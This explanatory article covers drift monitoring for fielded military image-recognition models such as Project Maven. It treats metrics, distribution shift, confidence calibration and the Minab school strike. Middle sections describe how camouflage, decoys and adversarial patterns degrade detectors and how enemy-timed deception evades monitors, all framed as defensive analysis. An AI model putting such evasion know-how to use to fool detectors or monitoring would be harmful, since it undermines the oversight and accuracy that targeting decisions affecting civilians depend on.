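# Monitoring Fielded Military AI for Performance Drift Using Operational Data

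## What is performance drift, and what does monitoring for it involve?

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find objects in the images that drones, satellites and ships collect. The best-known example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies computer vision to surveillance imagery. Developers train such a model on pictures that people have labelled, test it on others, and hand it to units in the field. The model then usually stays the same until somebody updates it, while the terrain, the season, the cameras and the enemy's vehicles change. Performance drift is a fall over time in how well the fielded model does its task, measured against its accepted baseline. Monitoring means using operational data to detect such a fall, finding the cause and responding to it.

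The term "drift" has no settled meaning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses "model drift", "concept drift" and "drift" to mean worse performance after the operating environment has changed. Statisticians use "concept drift" only for one narrow kind of change in data, and many software tools use "drift" for any change in the incoming data, harmful or not. Performance drift, a decline in a model's performance, is distinct from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developers trained and tested it on. Distribution shift can cause performance drift, but often does not.

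Public knowledge of how monitoring works comes mainly from official guidance and reviews of civilian machine learning. Neither includes measurements from fielded targeting systems, so the tank counts used to illustrate the measures below are invented.

### Detections, thresholds, precision and recall

An object-recognition model takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each detection consists of a box around part of the image, a label such as "tank", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Detections with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily correct 90% of the time, though developers can adjust a model so that its scores match its accuracy more closely.

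Many patches of ground receive a low score for "tank", so somebody has to choose a threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. Suppose 1,000 images contain 50 tanks. With the threshold at 0.5, the model returns 40 detections labelled "tank", of which 30 are tanks and 10 are trucks, sheds or shadows. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of the objects present that the model detects, here 30 out of 50, or 60%, since it missed 20 tanks.

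Now an operator raises the threshold to 0.8. The model returns 24 detections, of which 22 are tanks. Precision rises to 92% and recall drops to 44%, although the model has not changed. A baseline is therefore of little use unless it records the threshold alongside precision and recall.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, works badly for rare objects. The Department of Defense gives the example of a predictor that always says no terrorist attack is coming, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. Combined scores can also mislead because they may not reflect which errors matter most to users. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67 at the lower threshold and 0.59 at the higher one, which makes the lower setting look better. That setting might suit a crew searching for a missile launcher but not a targeting cell that must check every detection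 by hand. The Department tells testers to ask the system's intended users which type of error is worse for them.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of image and label, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

Distribution shift means that P(x, y), the joint distribution of images x and labels y, differs between the field and the training data. P(x) describes which images turn up, P(y) how common each kind of object is, P(y | x) which label is correct for a given image, and P(x | y) what objects of a given kind look like. The three standard forms of shift differ in which of these factors has changed. This scheme appears in DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation of a Pentagon-linked software library for checking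 image data, and in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a paper on medical AI.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. DataEval's example is a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. A tank's correct label is the same in fog, but the model trained on few foggy pictures, so its earlier test results may not hold there.

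In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. If the model from the tank example, with its threshold back at 0.5, is moved to a quiet sector where 1,000 images contain 5 tanks instead of 50, it still finds 60% of the tanks, which is now 3. It also still mistakes about 10 trucks, sheds and shadows for tanks. Precision falls from 75% to 23%, although the model, the camera and the appearance of the tanks are unchanged. An analyst in that sector would have good reason to complain that the software had become much worse, even though its recall had not changed.

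Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. It can occur when a new vehicle variant resembles an existing class but belongs in a different one. Captured equipment has the same effect if the labels include which side a vehicle fights for, because once an army puts captured tanks into service, images that look the same as before need a different label.

Each form of drift needs a different repair. Covariate shift calls for new labelled pictures from the new conditions, and the old ones remain valid. Label shift may need no new pictures, since DataEval recommends rebalancing the training data or moving the threshold. After concept drift, some of the old training labels are wrong, and somebody has to find and correct them before retraining can help. Real events usually involve more than one form. For example, a move to a new front can bring unfamiliar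 terrain, a different mix of vehicles and a few new variants in the same week.

### Why testing before fielding cannot replace monitoring

Testers could try the model in fog, in snow and against rare targets before anyone relies on it, but the number of cases makes this difficult. Ten kinds of terrain, six of weather, four seasons, five sensors, ten vehicle types and five degrees of concealment make 60,000 combinations, and 300 labelled examples of each would come to 18 million.

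Engineers normally avoid this problem by testing some points and inferring what happens between them. The Department of Defense argues that no underlying theory supports that inference for machine learning, where a small change in the input can change the output abruptly. It concludes that comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible for many AI components". Combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few factors at a time instead of all of them together, helps somewhat. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023), a Virginia Tech report that the Pentagon's guidebook draws on, cites studies suggesting that interactions among six or fewer features trigger most software failures. Covering every pair of values in the example could take little more than 100 conditions. But the method covers only the factors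 that testers thought to list, and it still needs the correct answer for each test image, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe as missing in most scenarios.

Even exhaustive testing before deployment would miss conditions that arise later. The Department of Defense attributes drift to the use of a model in a new context or for a new mission, to adversaries' responses to friendly tactics, and to general changes in the world. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that leads on AI, had already warned on a slide in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) that data drift degrades performance and that adversaries adapt to a system's weaknesses. Its *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) advised that testing and evaluation "cannot stop at deployment". Updates add to the problem because every retrained model is a new one, and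 the earlier test results apply to the previous version.

Civilian authorities reason the same way. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology observe that evaluations before release take place mostly in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but they say its concepts apply to other kinds. Tests before release are still needed because they supply the baseline for later comparison. If the test images are too similar to the training images, however, that baseline will be too high, and lower performance in the model's first week of use will reflect a flaw in the test rather than a change over time.

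### The monitoring loop

Monitoring is a repeating cycle of recording the model's inputs, outputs and user corrections, comparing that record with the baseline, diagnosing any difference, and acting on the diagnosis. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle, based on a review of 94 academic and industry sources.

Recording has to be planned when the system is designed. The Department of Defense points out that measuring drift may require instruments on the model's inputs and outputs that no single mission needs, and that these instruments compete with other demands on the design margin. If a drone transmits only its detections, for example, nobody on the ground can later review an image in which it missed a tank.

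The record can hold three kinds of evidence, and they differ in what they can reveal.

| Evidence | What a change in it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the images, with time, place and sensor settings | Covariate shift, such as fog or new terrain; also a failing camera | Whether the model's answers have become worse |
| Outputs: detections, labels and confidence scores | More or fewer detections, a different mix of labels, falling confidence | Errors that the model makes with high confidence |
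| Correct answers: operators' confirmations and rejections, later checks | Precision and, if people also check images without detections, recall | Errors in cases that nobody checked |

Inputs and outputs are easy to collect because the machine produces them anyway. But no statistical analysis of them alone can detect pure concept drift, in which P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not. A fixed model computes its outputs from its inputs alone, so if P(x) stays the same, the distribution of outputs does too. Detecting this drift requires correct answers, which often arrive late or not at all in civilian systems and are scarcer still in combat. Operators' rejections help measure precision but are little help with recall, because operators rarely report objects the system failed to detect.

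Measured precision can differ from the baseline by chance alone. Suppose the accepted precision is 75% and operators check 40 detections in a week. If nothing has changed, the number correct will be between 25 and 35 in about nineteen weeks out of twenty. A week with 26 correct, or 65%, is therefore no proof of a problem, but a week with 20 is worth investigating. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side of 75% requires roughly 300 checked detections, and more if many of them show the same vehicle in successive frames.

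Confirming a difference does not identify its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of civilian monitoring research, illustrates this with a website whose logs show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers explains the drop, the engineers should wait. If a rival's sale has really changed young customers' behaviour, they should retrain the model. If the data format has silently changed, they should repair the pipeline. The statistical alert is identical in all three cases, so the engineers need information from outside the model to tell them apart.

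A military unit faces the same problem, but with different causes. Suppose operators suddenly reject twice as many detections as before. If the rejections all come from one aircraft, its camera is the likely cause, and the remedy is to repair it. Retraining the model on that camera's images would adapt it to the fault, and it might then perform worse once the camera was fixed.

An out-of-date reference database can cause errors even when the model labels a building or vehicle correctly, because the wider system may match it to an old entry on who occupies the site or which unit owns the vehicle. The commander then receives a wrong report, although the model's precision and recall are unchanged. The entry has to be corrected, since retraining the model on new images would not help.

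Misuse is harder to separate from drift. A crew may have lowered the threshold, or used a model built to find trucks in the desert to look for boats. If nobody approved the new use, changing the setting back or instructing the crew solves the problem. If commanders do want the new mission, the Department of Defense would count the poor results as drift, and the developers need new data. Users can also stop checking the model's outputs, so rejections fall and the record looks better than the model is. The classification by Rao and colleagues has separate categories for whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure delivers consistent service, and how people interact with it.

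Once the cause of the drift is diagnosed, the response can be to fix data, change the configuration, return to an earlier model, retrain, restrict what the system may do, or alter code, according to Naveed and colleagues. Restriction is often the quickest choice for a commander, who can order crews not to rely on the model over snow until a better version arrives. All of this work needs people who are still in post, and the Department of Defense warns that programmes must keep and fund test teams and equipment that would ordinarily be cut after fielding.

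How well the loop works in practice is much less certain than how it should work. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does most of the observing and alerting, while setting up the monitors, investigating alerts and responding to them still depend heavily on people. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled trials, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Leest and colleagues report that statistical tests raise too many alerts when nobody has specified what normal variation looks like, and a unit at war has fewer people to spare for sorting through them than a web company does.

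## Why do military models lose accuracy after they are fielded?

A fielded model usually loses accuracy because the images it receives change while the model stays the same. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, points out that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field. The public evidence on military systems consists mostly of officials' statements, practitioners' judgement and press reports. The best-known figures come from a test of an experimental program, not from a system in service.

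### Changes that need no enemy

A model learns whatever separates a tank from its surroundings in the training pictures, including things that have little to do with tanks, such as shadows. At the latitude of Kyiv, a vehicle three metres high casts a noon shadow about 1.5 metres long in June and about 10 metres long in December. A model trained only on pictures from summer flights has had no examples of the December shadow. Snow also changes the contrast, because a vehicle that was paler than the surrounding grass is darker than snow.

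Shelby Pierson, former analysis director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, recalls in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s remained sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Deep learning has since replaced those methods, but press reports of Project Maven losing accuracy in snow and jungle suggest that the sensitivity persists.

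A change of camera or altitude can reduce a model's accuracy as much as a change of season. A tank seven metres long is 70 pixels long in an image where each pixel spans 10 centimetres of ground, but only 23 pixels long where each spans 30 centimetres. The tank then fills a ninth of its former area in the image, and its gun barrel, which is narrower than a single pixel, may vanish. The National Academies list sensor noise, gaps in the data and faulty equipment among the things that vary in operation, and say that theory does not yet explain well how AI models behave when they occur. Every sensing system has to cope with such faults, but the committee considers many AI models different because they often fail in brittle ways that people do not expect.

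Accuracy can also change when the supplier updates the model, even if operating conditions stay the same. Speakers told the National Academies' committee that performance could change significantly with every update to a fielded model. An update that improves average performance can still make the model worse for a particular unit. Suppose the old version finds 60% of tanks and 60% of missile launchers, while the new one finds 75% of tanks and 45% of launchers. If there are nine tanks for every launcher, recall over both classes rises from 60% to 72%, but a unit that hunts launchers detects a quarter fewer of them.

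The new version may also score its detections differently. A crew that keeps its old threshold of 0.8 could then receive many more false alarms or many fewer detections. The National Academies therefore call for regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests, whenever a model is retrained. The monitoring record should also include the model's version number. Without it, analysts could blame a change in the enemy's behaviour for a fall in accuracy that began on the day of an update.

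### The Air Force test of 2021

A US Air Force experiment showed how a military model can fail on unfamiliar images. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One in December 2021, reports an account of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An experimental target-recognition program performed well on its first data, which came from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time on the new data, while its stated confidence was 90%.

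For the program, the change that Defense One described as a "subtle tweak" altered the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles at once. It may look subtle to a person, who can imagine a missile from above. A missile seen from the side has a visible nose and tail, but from overhead it is a narrow strip that resembles a pipe or a trailer. When several missiles lie side by side, the software also has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

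The published account does not show which of the three changes caused the drop in accuracy. To separate their effects, testers would need to try all eight combinations of two sensors, two angles, and one missile or several. Simpson did not name the dataset or the number of images, and he did not define "accurate", so the 25% could be precision, recall or the share of images that the program handled correctly. He also gave no figure for the program's accuracy under the original conditions. The result is therefore good evidence that a change of viewpoint and sensor can severely reduce a model's accuracy, but a poor basis for predicting how much accuracy another model would lose, especially a newer one.

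Simpson blamed the data rather than the algorithm, saying "we fed it the wrong training data". Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in Defense One, also attributed such brittleness to too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights, but the Air Force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones. Pierson reports that even where real images exist, classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining.

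### Why the confidence score stayed high

Simpson found the confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. He gave no technical reason for it, but the way in which most classifiers compute their scores suggests one. The last layer of the network gives each class k a raw score z_k, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into confidences that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

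With two classes, "missile" and "background", the softmax confidence depends only on the difference between the raw scores. Suppose a clear, familiar picture scores 8.0 for "missile" and 5.8 for "background". The difference is 2.2, which gives 90% confidence in "missile". An unfamiliar picture might score only 1.0 and −1.2, but the difference, and so the confidence, would be the same. The softmax discards the information that neither class fits the second picture well, and it does not measure whether a picture resembles the training data.

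Confidence can even rise on unfamiliar inputs. In a simple model, the difference between the scores might be 1.1 times the contrast between an object and the ground. Training pictures with contrasts of up to 2 gave confidences of up to 90%. A new sensor produces sharper pictures, in which a metal roof has a contrast of 4. The difference in scores is then 4.4, and the model labels the roof a missile with nearly 99% confidence. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also extrapolate from what they learned, and ordinary training does not limit how far they do so.

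Developers can calibrate scores that are too high, for example by dividing all the raw scores by a constant before applying the softmax. They choose the constant using test images from the conditions they already have. If it is 2, the 90% in the example becomes 75%. The model uses the same constant on images from the new sensor, where 75% may be just as wrong. Scores that were well calibrated at acceptance can therefore be badly calibrated a month later.

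The gap between confidence and accuracy matters because people and software use confidence scores to filter detections. An operator who sees 100 detections at 90% confidence expects about 10 errors. At the accuracy Simpson reported, about 75 would be wrong, if his figure is the share of detections that were correct. Raising the confidence threshold would not reliably help, because the program gave high scores to its wrong answers.

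### Camouflage, decoys and altered vehicles

Defense One reasonably concluded from the Air Force program that AI is vulnerable to spoofing, even though nobody was trying to deceive the program. An enemy who learns the conditions under which a model fails can try to create them. Adversary-induced shift is distribution shift that an opponent causes on purpose. The most familiar methods of causing it are older than AI, and they affect a detector in different ways.

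Camouflage changes how real targets look, so it mainly lowers recall. Decoys look like targets but are not, so they lower precision. A perfect decoy causes concept drift, because an image that used to deserve the label "tank" no longer does. The invented tank detector from the previous section receives 1,000 images with 50 tanks, finds 60% of the tanks and raises 10 false alarms. Suppose that camouflage nets cut its recall to 20% on the tanks they cover, and that it mistakes 60% of decoys for tanks.

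| Situation | Detections | Correct detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60% |
| 40 decoys added | 64 | 30 | 47% | 60% |
| Nets over half the tanks | 30 | 20 | 67% | 40% |
| Nets over half the tanks and 17 decoys | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40% |

The last row has the same number of detections as the first, but the detector now misses 30 tanks instead of 20, and half of its detections are false.

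Models can also lose accuracy when vehicles are modified. Pierson notes that analysis often requires only knowing that an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-made tanks. A model tells these tanks apart by small details, which armour bolted to a turret can cover. Crews may add equipment only for protection and still make old training pictures less useful, as with the metal cages that many tanks in Ukraine now carry against drones. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed dataset risk "rapid obsolescence" as adversaries modify equipment and use deception. Her experience gives the warning weight, but she cites no measurements for it.

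Whether a change disguises a vehicle depends on the sensor. A visible-light camera records colour and shadow, while an infrared camera records heat, so a tank that has just been driven looks different in infrared from one that has stood overnight. A radar image consists of echoes from surfaces and edges, and changes with the viewing angle and with anything mounted on the hull. New paint may therefore disguise a tank from one sensor but not another. When two sensors cover the same ground, a sudden disagreement between them is a useful warning, although it does not establish which is wrong.

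Weapon makers take the problem into account when they decide where to use autonomy. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". This is a supplier's judgement, not a test result, but suppliers have little reason to invent limits to their own products.

Deliberate patterns differ from traditional camouflage because they are meant to mislead the software, whether or not they mislead a person. They rely on a weakness that Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe, in which an attacker's subtle changes to an image cause a model to misbehave. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite work by Szegedy and others, who manipulated an image classifier's output with pictures that looked the same as natural ones.

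Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, and every pixel changes by the same tiny amount. If the changes are in random directions, most of them cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 100 times the effect of a single pixel. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, it shifts by 10,000 times that effect. Sensor noise behaves like the random changes, so a model can tolerate a good deal of noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern designed to cause errors.

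Fooling a model is harder for an enemy on a battlefield than for a researcher who can edit an image file. The enemy has to put the pattern on the vehicle itself, and it must work through haze, from a distance and at angles the enemy does not control. The enemy also needs some idea of how the model works and rarely sees its output. Laboratory results with edited images therefore overstate how well the same method would work in the field. They do show that a model's tolerance of ordinary noise is no evidence that it resists deliberate changes, so a test for one cannot replace a test for the other.

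### Why enemy-made shift is harder to monitor

Some ordinary changes in conditions hurt a model and others don't, and testers can estimate the average effect by sampling. But an opponent will look for the changes that do the most harm. Suppose there are twenty ways to alter a vehicle's appearance, of which nineteen lower recall by 2 percentage points and one lowers it by 40. A random choice would lower recall by about 4 points on average. An enemy who can find the worst option will use it every time, so the average from testing is a poor guide to the loss in combat.

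Statistics on incoming images can miss a change that affects only the targets, such as new camouflage nets on tanks. Fog alters nearly every pixel, so a simple measure of contrast will detect it. But a tank that covers 60 by 30 pixels fills only 0.015% of an image of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. If 50 such tanks appear in 1,000 images and all of them get new nets, fewer than one pixel in 100,000 changes, and average brightness, contrast and colour stay almost the same. A monitor that examines only the area around each detection would be more sensitive, but it would miss tanks that the model no longer detects.

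The number of detections is not much better as a signal. In the table, nets alone reduce it from 40 to 30. But if detections vary from week to week as independent chance events do, a weekly count that averages 40 will fall between 28 and 52 in about nineteen weeks out of twenty, so a fall to 30 could be due to chance. Even when the fall is clear, the enemy may have moved the tanks away, and intelligence officers would have to rule that out before anyone could blame the model.

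An opponent can also choose when a model loses accuracy. Suppose a detector's precision is 75% on 27 days and falls to 25% on the one day when the enemy uses decoys and attacks. With the same number of detections every day, precision for the four weeks is 73%, which looks normal. Seasonal snow lasts for months, so a unit has time to notice the effect and adapt, but a one-day deception may be over before anybody has checked the detections. The enemy can also save the next deception until the developers have dealt with the first.

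Deception can also fool the people who check the model's answers. An analyst may mistake a good decoy for a real target and confirm the detection, and the record will then count it as correct. A pattern designed to fool only software, such as a strange design on a vehicle's roof, may be conspicuous to a person. But operators mostly look at images in which the model has found something, so they may never see the ones in which the pattern hid the vehicle.

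The first sign of a shift caused by an adversary may come from outside the model, such as a captured vehicle, a report from troops on the ground or an attack by units the software missed. The response then has to be fast, but Pierson sees approval processes as an obstacle because they treat AI as finished software and freeze the model while the adversary continues to adapt. An enemy could also plant corrupted images in the data collected for retraining, and retraining would then make the model worse.

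### When the data are out of date and the model is not at fault

Wrong targets in AI-assisted systems are not always caused by drift. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

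The New York Times (2026) published the first detailed explanation on 11 March. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told the newspaper that officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school as a military target. The building had once belonged to an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that it later had public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

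According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also based on Bloomberg's reporting, an analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but no one updated the database. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

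*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts asking users to re-verify old records. According to CNN's three sources, commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites, such as the school next to a naval base, until later. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

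Reports disagree about AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failure. In September, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, alongside old intelligence, a compressed schedule and cuts to civilian-protection staff. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising that investigation, explains that some staff at Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, since people may have relied on the software for a check it was not performing, even if it did not malfunction.

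None of this is an official public finding. All details of the inquiry come from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A UN-backed mission has published a finding that there are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The White House dismissed the finding.

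If the reported cause is right, the strike is an example of the out-of-date reference database problem described earlier, not of performance drift. The error was already in the database, and The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. Retraining a model would not have moved the analyst's remark from one system to another.

Unlike drift, errors from stale data grow with the age of the record, not with changes in the images. If 1% of fixed sites changed use each year (an invented rate), about 96 of every 1,000 records left untouched for ten years would be wrong. More accurate image recognition does not lower that number unless someone takes new pictures and compares them with the old records. Computer vision can help with the comparison, and Pierson lists detecting changes against a known baseline among its proven uses. Zee News reported that after the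 strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

Stale records are much easier to monitor than drift in one respect, because a date in each record is enough to reveal its age, without correct answers from the battlefield. According to CNN, the Pentagon's software already did this. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* adds that two of the sources believed the decision to proceed anyway had directly contributed to the strike.

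## What has been reported about Project Maven's accuracy and retraining?

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and its models now feed the Maven Smart System, which US forces used against Iran. Officials and reporters have quoted accuracy figures for those models since the first deployment, usually without describing the test behind them. The fullest account is *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026) notes in his review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, that the project has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests for years and that its budget is secret. He also suggests that some of Manson's sources may have given her a curated view. Nearly all the figures describe models from before 2025, so they don't measure what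 Maven can do today.

### The first deployment, December 2017

Analysts first used Maven's algorithms over a battlefield in December 2017, on video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days and around 80% after just over a week. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days.

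The team trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the software needed local tuning because the place where it was deployed looked different. He said there might be more scrub brush, fewer buildings, or animals that certain videos had not shown. He considered the first five days of a real deployment the time to adjust the algorithm.

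Accounts differ on where this happened. Government Executive gave an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Five months later, according to C4ISRNET, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, said the first algorithm had gone to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* dated the African deployment to December, and Manson places it in Somalia. These accounts probably describe the same event. If so, the model had moved from video of the Middle East to video of East African bush, a bigger change than readers could have guessed in 2017.

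The rise from 60% to 80% suggests that local retraining works, but Government Executive does not give the number of objects behind it. For a measured share p and n checked objects, the usual approximation to a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 30 objects at each stage, a result of 60% has an interval of about 42% to 78%, and a result of 80% has an interval of about 66% to 94%. The improvement is 20 points, give or take 23, so it could be zero. With 100 objects at each stage, the margin would shrink to 12 points, and chance would no longer be a good explanation. Video makes samples look larger than they are, because one car filmed for ten seconds at 30 frames a second gives 300 pictures of the same car.

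Even a large sample would not show whether the later video was easier, since the objects in the second week were not those of the first. The team could have settled this by running the original version and the sixth refinement on the same later footage, excluding any clips used for retraining. Government Executive reports no such comparison.

Special operators who used the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, Kraus reports from Manson's book. Manson gave one reason in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The algorithm judged each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, and it also picked up everything in view. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and tune the software. The analysts began to use it again, and during a live raid it detected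 a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Both accounts can be right if they count different things. Suppose a video contains 50 objects, and the software correctly labels 40 of them but also draws boxes around 60 bushes, rocks and shadows. An official can truthfully report that it identifies 80% of the objects, while an operator can complain just as accurately that 60% of its detections are wrong.

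Flicker creates a similar ambiguity. If a model detects a parked car in 60% of frames, its recall is 60% when testers count frames and 100% when they count cars. Software that carries a detection over from one frame to the next would show the operator a steady box without improving the model.

### Retraining in a day, 2018

By May 2018 the project had reached about six locations in Africa and the Middle East. According to Floyd, analysts there had a button on their screen marked "train AI". An analyst who saw the software mistake a palm tree for a person, for example, could press it to save the video frames just before and after the error. The frames went to a labelling team outside the theatre, which corrected the label and passed them to the algorithm's developer. The developer retrained the model and sent it back to the field. Floyd said the whole loop had taken about a day or less.

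Like other operator corrections, these mostly record false alarms, because analysts can't report a person whom both they and the software missed. Retraining on such data could therefore raise precision without changing recall, and a single "accuracy" figure would not show which of the two had improved.

Fast retraining also depends on good labels. Floyd praised the airmen who labelled images while they waited for security clearances. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the service volunteers were inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies, with varying success, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Bad labels harm training and distort test results. For example, if a tenth of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will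 score 90%.

Floyd expected the project to have separate algorithms for different regions and wanted operators to choose the one that suited their mission. Separate algorithms limit the harm from distribution shift but multiply the work of monitoring. Checking one model's precision to within five points takes roughly 300 reviewed detections, as calculated earlier, so checking two dozen models, each with its own region or type of object, would take about 7,200.

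Operators could also set the confidence threshold with a slider. Floyd said some might want to see only detections scored at 80% or higher, while others might go down to 20% to catch things they would not normally notice. He said the algorithm had already picked up objects in the field that people had missed. An accuracy figure for Maven is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

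The project intended to field imperfect software. Floyd spoke of giving an airman "an 80 percent capability" and a good user guide, knowing that retraining would begin on the first day. His number was a rule of thumb, separate from the 80% of December 2017. According to Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project day to day, went further, arguing that putting AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and to build a new generation's trust in it. The experience in Somalia partly supports his argument, because archived video from elsewhere could not have shown the local scrub. But the first users there lost patience with the unreliable software and unplugged it.

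### Jungle, snow and damaged tanks

Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. People there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines fell to "30 percent or lower", and that both the objects and the background were different.

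Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Even if testers had checked only 30 objects in each country, the 95% interval for the drop would be about 17 to 63 points. The cause is less certain. If "success rate" means precision, some of the drop could come from there being fewer objects to find, just as the invented tank detector lost more than 50 points of precision by moving to a quiet sector. Manson's description of software that could not recognise things makes lost recall more likely, but the percentages do not prove it.

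After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help run a targeting cell. The cell's algorithms could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they could not help judge whether a strike had worked. Detection scores were between 10% and 30%, Manson told The Wire China.

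Staff responded with a rushed retraining effort. They gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and pressed Microsoft and Amazon to improve the algorithms overnight, Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The scores began to recover, but she says this took time and gives no later figure.

Labelling is one reason why. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that training one algorithm takes perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. At 30 seconds an image, labelling them would take about 83 hours, or just over eight hours each for ten people. Developers who adapt an existing model can use fewer images, but it is better to start collecting them before a war begins.

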